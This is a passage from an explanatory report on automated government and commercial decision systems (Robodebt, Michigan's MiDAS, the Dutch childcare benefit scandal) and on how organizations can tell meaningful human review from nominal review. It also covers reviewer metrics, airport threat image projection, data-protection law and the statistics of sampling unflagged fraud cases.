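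The department tried the same thing in the Federal Court. When a recipient named Masterton sued in 2019, it recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. On November 19, 2019, the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. Shortly afterward, a second lawsuit, by a recipient named Amato, ended with a declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt.

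### Repayment and compensation in Australia

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. In 2020 it announced it would refund what it had collected and cancel the rest. It also settled a class action for about $112 million, which it paid out in 2022.

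Evidence from the Royal Commission led the recipients' lawyers to challenge that settlement. They added a claim of misfeasance in public office, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On June 23, 2026, Beach approved a further $475 million. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of a Robodebt victim.

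According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who choose a fixed payment should get it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped using income averaging.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the scheme's development and later became prime minister. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution, because their key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

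### MiDAS and automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. Government Technology reports that from October 1, 2013, to August 7, 2015, MiDAS made fraud findings without human backup, on cases dating back as far as 2007.

The agency made many of these findings by averaging earnings, as Australia did, but over a quarter instead of a year. Suppose a welder earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses his job, and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. His $6,000 averages about $462 a week over the 13 weeks, so he seems to have hidden wages in all seven weeks of his claim.

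Michigan's software classed the welder's case as fraud, which is a judgment about his intent, whereas Australia's would have classed it as an overpayment. Claimants who sued in federal court alleged that MiDAS sent a questionnaire to their online accounts and treated a failure to answer as fraud. Averaged earnings are not good evidence of intent, and neither is an unanswered questionnaire, because a welder who has found a new job may have stopped checking his account.

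Michigan's unemployment agency fined some innocent people tens of thousands of dollars, according to *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) by FOX 17, which had reported on the problems for about a year. The state's auditors found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people. Claimants who didn't know which weeks were in dispute would have struggled to show that they had been out of work in those weeks.

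### What the 93 percent covers

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that a review of some of them found it was wrong 93 percent of the time. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the 93 percent applies to determinations made by the computer. It is not an error rate for all 53,633 cases.

The agency has acknowledged making about 20,000 false accusations during the period without human backup. If these are the 93 percent of reviewed findings that were wrong, the review covered roughly 21,500 findings, probably most of the ones the computer had made alone.

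Staff had some part in about 28,000 other findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency upheld 7,582 of the first 14,454 it reviewed and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent. If it reversed the rest at the same rate, about two-thirds of the findings in the two groups combined were wrong.

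The error rate was half as high when staff were involved, but this may be because they handled a different kind of case. In 72 percent of the reversals, the finding was overturned because the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. Employees had taken some part in these cases, yet the agency still issued fraud findings on evidence as weak as that in the welder's case.

A reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was honest. After the US Department of Labor disallowed the averaging, the agency reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers often failed to do. Some of these claimants may have worked while they collected benefits. Excluding the averaging cases, the agency reversed only about 13 percent of the findings it reviewed, but it was checking its own work, and an outside reviewer might have reversed more.

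From August 2015 only trained staff could make a fraud finding. In August 2017 the agency finished its reviews and was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Bridge Michigan reports that the state also agreed to sweeping reforms that year and paid out more money in the fall of 2022. The later payment, $20 million, settled a class action after Michigan's supreme court ruled that claimants could seek damages for a violation of their constitutional rights. The state also hired the consulting firm Deloitte for $78 million to replace MiDAS, work that was still under way at the end of 2023.

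### Nationality in the Dutch risk model

The Dutch tax administration has an office that helps parents pay for childcare and reclaims the money if they turn out not to qualify. About 583,000 households were receiving this benefit when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, investigated the office for a 2020 report. The office used a model to score applications by risk, and staff examined the high-scoring ones and made the decisions. Unlike MiDAS, the model worked as an ordinary flagging rule.

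From at least March 2016 to October 2018, the model used applicants' nationality as one of its indicators. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other violations, including the office's keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationality until June 2020. The office should have deleted these records in 2014, but in May 2018 it still had them for over 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The regulator treated the stored records and the risk indicator as separate violations, so the 1.4 million is not the number of people the model marked as risky.

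Careful review of each file could not have corrected the unequal selection by nationality. Suppose 10,000 Dutch and 10,000 foreign parents apply, and 5 percent of each group have made a mistake. Because of nationality, the model sends staff 1,000 Dutch files and 3,000 foreign ones, picked at random within each group. The reviewers judge every file correctly and find 50 mistakes among the Dutch parents and 150 among the foreign ones. A foreign parent who made a mistake is still three times as likely as a Dutch one to face a demand for repayment. A reviewer can't see this in a single file, because the evidence is in the 16,000 files nobody opened. Telling her which indicators raised the score would help her recognize a bad reason for suspicion, but she would still need the selection figures for both groups to see how unequal the treatment was.

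### The repayment law and the group investigations

The risk model influenced which parents the office examined. An examination could ruin a family because of the repayment rules, which would have applied equally to parents picked at random without software. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a couple received €10,000 for the year and should have paid €1,000, but could prove paying only €900. For years the office typically reclaimed the whole €10,000 in such cases, and the highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

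Officials also investigated childcare agencies they suspected of organized fraud, and stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used them. They suspected these parents because of their choice of agency, not their individual scores. The best-known of these investigations dates from 2014, before the period for which the regulator established that the model used nationality.

The discriminatory algorithm was therefore only part of the affair. It added unequal scrutiny to a system that already punished small errors severely and sometimes treated parents as suspects by association. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee reported that ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts had all failed the parents, and the government resigned the next month. By then it had promised at least €30,000 to each of the tens of thousands of wronged parents.

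### Policy, law and software

The three systems differed in what was left for staff to do.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What raised suspicion | Tax records showed more income than the person had declared | Wage records suggested work during a claim | A high risk score or, separately, a link to a suspected agency |
| Who checked before the decision | Usually only the recipient | Nobody in many cases; staff had some part in others | Staff |
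| Why the check failed | The department had removed its own reviewers | Much of the review came years later, and staff had accepted averages too | Staff could not see unequal selection in a single file, and the law was harsh |
| Scale | About 433,000 people | 53,633 fraud findings | Tens of thousands of parents |

Australian ministers defended Robodebt as a way to recover taxpayers' money, and insisted that the system had not changed. That was partly true, because the department had used income averages before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement that the average matched her real income. Officials also told the Ombudsman that an average was the best available evidence when a recipient supplied nothing better. It was the best available only because the department had stopped using its legal power to ask employers for payslips.

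The Dutch government defended the model as protective. A paper published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, describes the office's aims from 2013 as countering improper use and preventing large repayment demands, especially where these would hit the applicant hard. That is a sensible reason to check an application early, but it doesn't justify the use of nationality. The Dutch Ministry of Finance (2021) reminded parliament that the responsible minister had accepted the regulator's conclusions.

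Dale (2023), the director of Michigan's agency, blamed many of its problems on "a technology system" installed under an earlier governor. The computer did make the findings, but managers had decided to let it do so without an employee and to accept a quarterly average as sufficient evidence.

The Australian inquiries put most of the blame on people. The Royal Commission criticized ministers and officials who continued the scheme despite legal advice, and Beach called it an "abrogation of ministerial responsibility". But the commission also faulted the automation. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun summed up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop".

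Having staff apply the same rule would not have helped much. In 2015 the Australian department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data if the recipient did not respond. An employee who followed that procedure would have sent the fruit packer the same bill. The old system protected her because the officer had to find out what she had really earned and could make her employer answer.

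Even so, manual work would have limited the damage, because it is slow. At 20,000 files a year, the department would have reached about 80,000 people in four years instead of 433,000. Far more employees would also have dealt with recipients, and some of those employees might have noticed that the debts made no sense.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations on automated decisions. It called for a clear way to seek review, explanations in plain language, and published rules and algorithms that outside experts could examine, and it asked the government to consider a body to audit such systems. Neither recommendation asked for a person to approve each decision. Published rules would have exposed both Australia's income averaging and the Dutch use of nationality. But exposure alone might not have ended either practice, since the Australian department went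 on averaging for almost three years after the welfare charities explained the error to its minister.

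## How to tell real review from nominal review

Nominal review exists on paper but has little chance of changing the outcome. A person's involvement in a decision is weak evidence that anybody could have changed it. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, reversed thousands of fraud findings in which its own employees had taken some part. To detect nominal review, an organization can examine its reviewers' working conditions and measure the effects of their reviews.

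### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) defines an effective overseer as someone who can change what happens, understands the situation well enough, controls her own attention and actions, and wants to do the job properly. For someone working through a queue, these four conditions translate into five practical needs.

| A reviewer needs | Observable sign that she has it |
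|---|---|
| Time | Her daily caseload, at the pace of a careful review, fits into her shift |
| Information beyond the score | Logs show that she opened records or made calls that gave her facts the software lacked |
| Competence | She decides cases with known answers correctly when the software's recommendation is hidden |
| Authority | Her decision takes effect without anyone's approval, and managers seldom undo it |
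| No penalty for disagreeing | People who often overrule the software get the same pay and ratings as equally accurate colleagues who rarely do |

The time available for each case is the easiest thing to check. If a careful review takes ten minutes and a reviewer has 120 cases in a shift of seven and a half hours, she can review at most 45 of them carefully. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, recommends a maximum caseload per shift and no other duties during review.

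Extra time helps reviewers little if they can see only the software's own inputs, as was apparently the case for Cigna's doctors. Reviewers should consider all relevant factors beyond those inputs, according to Dutch guidance from July 2025 summarized in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

A reviewer with formal authority to overrule the software may still let a doubtful output stand because she fears the consequences if the software turns out to be right, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The same paper describes how the English exams regulator used an algorithm in 2020 that gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An outside advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Besides authority over individual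 cases, the EDPS checklist includes the power to halt the whole system without reprisal, which reviewers need when they keep seeing the same error.

### How the usual measures mislead

Recorded review time can show that a case was closed too quickly for anyone to have read the file, but it can't confirm that someone read the files in longer reviews. An analyst who opens a case, answers her email and closes the case after 12 minutes has the same recorded time as one who read for 12 minutes. If managers set a minimum time, reviewers can wait until it has passed. Logging which documents each reviewer opens makes it harder to pass off waiting as review, though a reviewer can still open a document without reading it.

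Managers also count overrides, the cases in which a reviewer changes the software's decision. Suppose software makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 200 of them, or 2 percent, wrong. Four reviewers each check all 10,000 (invented figures):

| What the reviewer does | Override rate | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides exactly the wrong decisions | 2% | 200 | 0 | 0 |
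| Overrides 200 decisions at random | 2% | 4 | 196 | 392 |
| Overrides only the 50 most obvious errors | 0.5% | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The perfect reviewer and the random one have the same override rate, but the random one leaves nearly twice as many errors as someone who accepted everything. To tell the two apart, auditors have to establish the right answer in a sample of overrides. If they checked 100 from each reviewer, they would find that all of the perfect reviewer's overrides were justified, compared with about two of the random one's.

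Organizations need to check the decisions that reviewers accepted as well as the ones they overrode. A reviewer who overrides only obvious errors is right every time she overrides, but a sample of 1,000 decisions she accepted would contain about 15 errors.

If o is the override rate and a is the share of overrides that are right, review changes the error rate by

o × (1 − 2a)

Review reduces errors only if more than half the overrides are right. This standard treats all errors as equally serious. If wrongly denying a claim does ten times as much harm as wrongly paying one, overriding denials is worthwhile as long as more than one override in 11 is right.

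Setting a target for overrides makes the problem worse. If a new version of the software makes half as many errors, a perfect reviewer's override rate also halves, and a manager who insists on 2 percent will push her to reverse correct decisions. In the camera shop, the override rate is meaningful only if the screen recommends an outcome. A reviewer who clears 92 percent of alerts is not overriding the software, because the flags only mark cases for her to check.

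An organization can also give the same case to two people and see whether they agree. The EDPS checklist recommends independent review by more than one person for high-stakes decisions, with a record of how often they agree. But when most alerts are harmless, reviewers can agree often without examining them. Two reviewers who each close 92 percent of alerts at random will agree on 85 percent of them (0.92² + 0.08²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the two agree on 93 percent of alerts, kappa is (0.93 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.52, which means they reached only about half of the possible agreement above chance.

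A high kappa doesn't show that the reviewers are right. Two Michigan employees who both accepted quarterly wage averages as proof of fraud would have agreed on nearly every false accusation. Hiding the score and the first verdict from the second reviewer removes two common causes of shared error, but reviewers with the same training can still make the same mistakes.

Reversals on appeal leave out everyone who did not appeal, as the insurance cases showed. They may also understate errors in the decisions that were appealed, because an appeals officer who sees the first decision may defer to it.

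### Planted threats at airports

Almost no passenger carries a bomb, so an airport can't judge its X-ray staff by the bombs they find. Many airports instead use threat image projection, software that superimposes images of bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items on X-rays of baggage. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), studied its use at a European airport, where it added an image to 2.9 percent of cabin baggage X-rays.

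The screener knows that the system is in use but not which bImages it has altered. When she sees a threat, she presses a button, and a message immediately tells her whether the image was planted. If it was, she has to examine the bag again without the planted image, because it could also contain a real weapon. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. She also gets a message if she fails to react in time (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). Her score is the share of planted images she detects. At many airports, EU rules require a screener whose score is too low to retrain and pass a test before she returns to work.

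Buser and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones, because some images are much easier than others. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. In the first six months, 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for a first impression. If a test has a reliability of r₁, a test k times as long has a reliability of

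r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

An airport needs about 3.9 times as many images to raise reliability from 0.7 to 0.9, or roughly 360 per screener. By the last six months, it needed 189 images per screener to reach 0.7, because average scores had risen and most screeners scored near the top. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the screener, but more than 80 percent of the staff had seen too few images in that period to reach it.

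Screeners' scores on planted images predicted how well they found real objects. The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners caught 79 percent. For a typical screener, a planted-image score one standard deviation higher went with a covert-test success rate of roughly 85 percent instead of 79. Screeners scored higher on planted images than on covert tests, so we shouldn't expect a screener who finds 90 percent of planted threats to find 90 percent of real ones.

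The score also leaves out false alarms. A screener who pressed the button for every bag would get 100 percent, and the airport's system couldn't distinguish false alarms from bags rejected for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid.

It is less clear whether planting threats makes people better at finding real ones. Scores rose over the four years, but this could reflect experience, training, better hiring or familiarity with the images, and no comparison group worked without planted threats. The feedback could even do harm. A screener who has only ever seen planted threats may assume a bag is safe when she is told that nothing was planted in it. This is one reason Buser and colleagues want airports to keep running covert tests.

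### Whether screeners spot the fakes

Screeners say they sometimes recognize a planted image because it looks artificial. A bomb may seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle among neatly packed things. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images. Of those images, 34 percent had either a visual fault or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent for loose items in a tray and 8 percent for bags.

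Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested whether these faults made the threats easier to find. They had 83 other screeners search the same images, with and without the threat. Objects that seemed to pass through others were no easier to find. Badly aligned objects were easier to find, but they appeared in only about one image in six. Without them, the airport's screeners would have missed an estimated 12.8 percent of planted threats instead of 11.7 percent.

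So the objection is correct, but visual faults inflate the scores only slightly. Screeners' familiarity with the images may be a bigger problem, but this experiment did not test it. The airport in Buser's study had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with four views of each object, so at most about 500 objects. A screener saw an average of 345 planted images every six months. If the system drew them evenly, she saw each object more than once a year on average. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images annually, and Buser and colleagues advise replacing more of the easy ones when average scores approach 90 percent.

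### Planting cases in an office queue

The camera shop could plant fake orders modeled on past frauds in the reviewer's queue and withdraw them before they reached the warehouse. Each would need a phone number answered by someone posing as the customer, or the reviewer would quickly learn to recognize the fakes. The shop should also plant honest orders, so that she can't score well by canceling everything, and orders on which the screen recommends the wrong outcome, to see whether she defers to it. If she reviews 50 alerts a day and 3 percent of them are planted, she will need about 67 working days to see 100 planted orders.

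Planting test cases would be harder for a bank. A convincing fake customer needs years of plausible transactions, and if the bank reuses old files, the supposedly known answer may be just an earlier investigator's opinion. The EDPS checklist recommends planting anomalies regularly, but only when this doesn't impair reviewers' performance or affect members of the public.

### What the law counts as human involvement

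Organizations can gain legally by overstating how much their reviewers do. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* explains that an organization may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, the law permits it or the person affected explicitly consents. The restriction doesn't apply if a human reviewer takes a real part in the decision.

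Two court rulings in 2023 made this exemption harder to claim. In April, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and argued that staff had reviewed the decisions. A lower court accepted this argument, but the appeal court found that the reviews were not much more than a "purely symbolic act" and treated the decisions as solely automated (Fountain Court, 2023). The law firm BDK Advokati concludes that the reviewer must be authorized and competent to change the decision.

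In December the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. It held that producing a score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant credit. Having a bank clerk sign the refusal therefore doesn't necessarily take the case outside Article 22. The same reasoning might cover a fraud score that reviewers nearly always follow, though the court didn't say what percentage of the time a lender must follow a score to be drawing strongly on it.

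UK law distinguishes real review from nominal review. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act also made such decisions easier to use by replacing a general prohibition with permission subject to safeguards from February 5, 2026, as Erskine-Fox describes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

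*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), from the British data protection regulator, the ICO, sets out what makes human review "meaningful". The reviewer must assess the decision before it takes effect, be able and authorized to change it, understand the system and consider the relevant data. This applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. An exception queue fails this test for unflagged cases because nobody looks at them individually. That matters if the automatic outcome harms someone, for instance by refusing a benefit. Freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can also count as a significant decision, and a review the next morning doesn't make it a human one because the freeze has already taken effect.

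The ICO's draft guidance may leave a gap, because it says that a system that merely applies a simple rule set by a person is not making a decision of its own. An agency might use that to defend a crude formula like Robodebt's income averaging, although the ICO also gives an automated benefit assessment as an example of a solely automated decision. The guidance was still a draft in August 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), a statutory code is to follow, and courts will have to take it into account.

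Adding a reviewer doesn't exempt anyone from Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. The EU has postponed the duties until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. The article sets no minimum review time or detection rate, so an organization could claim to comply even if its reviewers have no time to use the stop button.

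### Green's case against relying on oversight

Legal scholars and regulators mostly try to make review more meaningful. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) thinks this is the wrong goal. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found that they rarely cited evidence that people could do the oversight the policies required.

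Most of the evidence Green found suggests that people can't oversee algorithms effectively. Police in London judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrule risk scores, they often do so to detain people whom the software recommended for release, and their overrides are harsher when the defendant is Black. Explaining the software's output can make oversight worse, and automation bias persists after training. Green concludes that even a reviewer with authority, information and instructions to think independently is unlikely to protect people reliably.

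Green's second argument is about politics. Officials will approve software they would otherwise reject if they believe a person will catch its errors. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing despite concerns about its accuracy and fairness, because judges kept their discretion. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee who clicked "approve" instead of the managers who bought the software. Green also rejects the idea that high override rates show that review is working. If officials want staff to overrule a system often, he argues, they should repair it or stop using it.

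Recent British evidence supports him on how organizations behave. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, the ICO reported in 2026 that many employers said their recruitment software only supported decisions, although there was often no meaningful human involvement. For individual behavior, the experiment in which biased AI advice misled clinicians also supports him.

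*Don't blame me* (2026) bears on his point about blame. In an experiment involving a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. This finding concerns people's feelings, not their performance, but it suggests that a powerless reviewer will probably feel less responsible for the outcome than an employer might expect.

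The main reply to Green is that review can work under better conditions than the bad ones in which it fails. He acknowledges that hotline staff in Allegheny County, who had information beyond the score, overrode many faulty scores. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that good oversight is more likely when designers give people work they can master and find meaningful. That study drew on workshops and theory and did not test whether such jobs reduce errors.

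The airport data are stronger evidence that an employer can measure vigilance and find out who needs training. But they don't refute Green, because the X-ray machines in the study had no automatic explosive detection, so the screeners were searching for threats themselves rather than reviewing a computer's decisions.

Green's critique also applies less to some queues than to others. When the camera shop's software holds an order without recommending an outcome, the reviewer makes the first decision, and she can phone the customer. Michigan's staff, who endorsed a fraud finding based on averaged wages, were instead supposed to correct a bad rule one case at a time. The EDPS agrees with Green about that second situation, saying in its checklist that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be used until its developers have fixed it.

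Green would keep human judgment. He wants an agency to justify the software in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then to obtain public approval. An agency could gather that evidence by having staff decide several hundred old cases with known answers, half with the software's recommendation and half without. If staff with the recommendation made as many errors as the software did alone, the agency would have no grounds for calling them a safeguard. Publishing the justification would help only if it were honest. The Australian officials who left income averaging out of their Cabinet proposal might also have left it out of a published justification.

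## Checking the cases nobody flagged

A reviewer can't catch fraud in a case she never sees. Planted orders and second opinions would show the camera shop how well she handles the 1,000 orders in her queue, but they wouldn't reveal the 20 frauds among the 99,000 orders that shipped. The queue's precision can even rise while the rule misses more fraud. Suppose thieves change their habits, and the rule now raises 600 alerts a month instead of 1,000 and catches 60 frauds instead of 80. Precision rises from 8 to 10 percent, but the number of missed frauds doubles from 20 to 40.

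Since a bank may never hear about the launderers it misses, someone has to review cases that the rule did not flag. Below-the-line testing samples cases just under the threshold to check whether the threshold is in the right place. Random sampling draws from all unreviewed cases to estimate how much the rule misses in total.

### How to test below the line

Suppose the bank in the tuning example now flags any café or other cash business that deposits more than $20,000 in a month. A test of that threshold has five steps:

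1. The bank chooses a band below the line, such as $15,000 to $20,000. A narrow band shows what a small change in the threshold would catch, but it must contain enough customers to sample.
2. It draws customers from the band at random. If analysts picked them, they might choose the strangest ones, or the quickest to close.
3. It mixes them with ordinary alerts and gives them to investigators who don't know which are which. An investigator who knows that a case fell below the line will expect it to be harmless and may demand more evidence before calling it suspicious.
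4. It compares the yield, the share of cases that end in a suspicious activity report (SAR), with the yield above the line.
5. It lowers the threshold, or records why it did not and who made that decision.

The third step is hard with a simple cash rule, because anyone who knows the threshold can see that $17,000 is below it. It is easier when the rule uses a score, since the bank can leave the score off the screen.

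Banks have been fined over the last step. Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage arm, investigated groups of alerts only if they scored 20 or more. Its own analyses had shown since at least April 2020 that some lower-scoring groups would have led to suspicious activity reports (SARs), according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*. The fine covered the period up to September 2024. The Legal 500 concludes from Bank of America's own penalty that a bank should never rerun a test just because it dislikes the result. When Bank of America revised its settings, it found that it had failed to file nearly 8,900 SARs, on transactions worth about $4 billion, according to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026).

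### What 47 cases can show

In one of U.S. Bank's tests, 17 of 47 sampled items (36 percent) led to a suspicious activity report, compared with 33.5 percent of the bank's ordinary alerts.

A sample of 47 is small, and another 47 items from the same band would have given a somewhat different result. One common way to express this uncertainty is Wilson's 95 percent confidence interval. If p is the share found in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96, the interval runs between the two values of

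(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 17 out of 47, that range is roughly 24 to 50 percent. The test therefore can't show whether items below the line were more or less likely to lead to a report than ordinary alerts. But the bank could have justified leaving them unread only if nearly all were harmless, and the test makes that very unlikely. To estimate the yield to within 5 percentage points, the bank would have had to review about 350 items. At an hour each (an invented figure), that would take one investigator about two months.

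A threshold is supposed to separate cases worth reviewing from those that aren't. If a case below the threshold is as likely to lead to a report as one above it, the level of suspicion doesn't justify reviewing one and ignoring the other. U.S. Bank's threshold was therefore in the wrong place for finding suspicious activity, although it may have kept payroll costs down.

Two narrow bands on either side of almost any threshold will have similar yields, though, because a café that deposits $19,900 is hardly different from one that deposits $20,100. The bank should therefore also look at how high the yields are. If one case in 500 leads to a report on both sides, the bank may have good reason to raise the threshold, but if one in three does, it should lower it. In the earlier notation, a case is worth reviewing as long as p × L is greater than c, so the bank should test successively lower bands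 until the yield is too low to justify a review. U.S. Bank's sample covered only the items nearest its caps, so it couldn't show how far down to go.

### Drawing at random from everything else

Random sampling answers a broader question, but the answer can be expensive when bad cases are rare. Suppose somebody checks n unflagged cases and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of all unflagged cases are bad, the chance that every one of the n draws is harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

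(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly equal to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a sample of n cases with no bad ones is consistent with a bad share of up to about 3/n, which is 1 percent for 300 cases and 0.1 percent for 3,000. If the sample contains one bad case, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

The invented card issuer screened a million payments and flagged 20,880 of them at its lower threshold. That left 979,120 unflagged payments, with 100 frauds among them. If it checks 3,000 of these at random, for £9,000, it will find 0.3 frauds on average, and about three samples in four will contain none. If it finds none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1 percent for the fraud rate among unflagged payments, or about 980 missed frauds. Since the issuer flagged 900 frauds, it can conclude only that its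 recall is probably at least 48 percent. The true figure is 90 percent.

The issuer might want to find about 25 frauds to get a usable estimate, which would mean checking about 245,000 payments at a total cost of £734,000. Reviewing every alert in its queue costs only £62,640. An issuer that hears from defrauded cardholders would be foolish to pay for the larger check, since it can count most of the frauds it missed by waiting a few weeks.

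The sample should also include alerts that software closed without human review. The law firm Willkie (2026) describes an OCC order against a bank whose automated system "auto-closed a very high percentage" of its alerts, including some that needed further review. Such a bank could report that its staff read every alert in the queue, because the software had already removed the others.

### Looking harder where the risk is higher

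The issuer can find more fraud with the same 3,000 checks if it stratifies, which means dividing the unflagged payments into groups and sampling each one separately. In this invented division, it takes 1,000 from each group:

| Unflagged payments | Number | Frauds among them | Frauds found on average | Payments each check stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just under the threshold | 20,000 | 50 | 2.5 | 20 |
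| From new accounts or for large sums | 59,120 | 30 | 0.5 | 59 |
| Everything else | 900,000 | 20 | 0.02 | 900 |

The sample now finds about three frauds on average, ten times as many as before. But the issuer can't simply scale that count up to the whole pool, because it deliberately sampled more heavily where fraud is more common. Suppose it finds three frauds in the first group, one in the second and none in the third. Scaling up from four frauds in 3,000 checks would give an estimate of about 1,300 for the whole pool. The correct method weights each fraud by the figure in the last column, which gives 3 × 20 + 1 × 59 = 119, close to the true 100.

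This accuracy comes with a weaker guarantee about the largest group. If a sample of 1,000 from 900,000 payments contains no fraud, the upper limit is still 0.3 percent, or 2,700 frauds, nearly three times the limit from the simple random sample. Stratifying works well if the issuer is right about where fraud is rare, but if it's wrong, it has moved most of its checks away from where they were needed.

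Risk-weighted sampling does the same thing case by case. The issuer might make each payment's chance of selection proportional to its amount, so that it checks one £5,000 payment in 50 and one £20 payment in 12,500. To estimate totals, it divides each result by that payment's chance of selection. A fraudulent £5,000 payment in the sample then represents 50 frauds and a fraudulent £20 payment represents 12,500, but each represents £250,000 in losses. The method therefore estimates the money lost to fraud well but the number of frauds poorly. Every payment still needs some chance of selection, because no calculation can correct for a group that the sample could never include.

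### Why new kinds of wrongdoing escape the test

A below-the-line test can't replace a random sample, because the rule determines which cases are near the line. A payment scores near the line if it looks somewhat like past frauds. If a thief took over a regular customer's account and ordered something she might have bought, the order would score close to zero, and so would thousands of others if the method spread. A shop could test just below its threshold every month, find almost no fraud and conclude that its rule was working.

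Some transactions never get a score. U.S. Bank let people who weren't its customers send cash through a large money transmitter at its branches, and those transfers bypassed its monitoring software. When the bank later examined six months of these transfers, it found over $12 million in suspicious transactions that it had failed to report, according to FinCEN. A sample from the software's records could not have included any of them. A bank should therefore draw its random sample from the ledger, which records every movement of money, and check whether each transaction reached the monitoring system.

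Organizations can also learn what their rules miss, with less work, from cases that come to light some other way. The Legal 500 advises banks to treat a high share of investigations prompted by the police or other institutions as a warning that their own monitoring is deficient. If the police ask a bank about 40 customers in a year and it had already flagged only ten of them, its rule may be catching about a quarter of the launderers whom the police notice. This estimate is rough because the police don't choose customers at random, and it will be too high if they found some of the ten through the bank's own reports.

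### Medicare, Facebook and a lawsuit over hip implants

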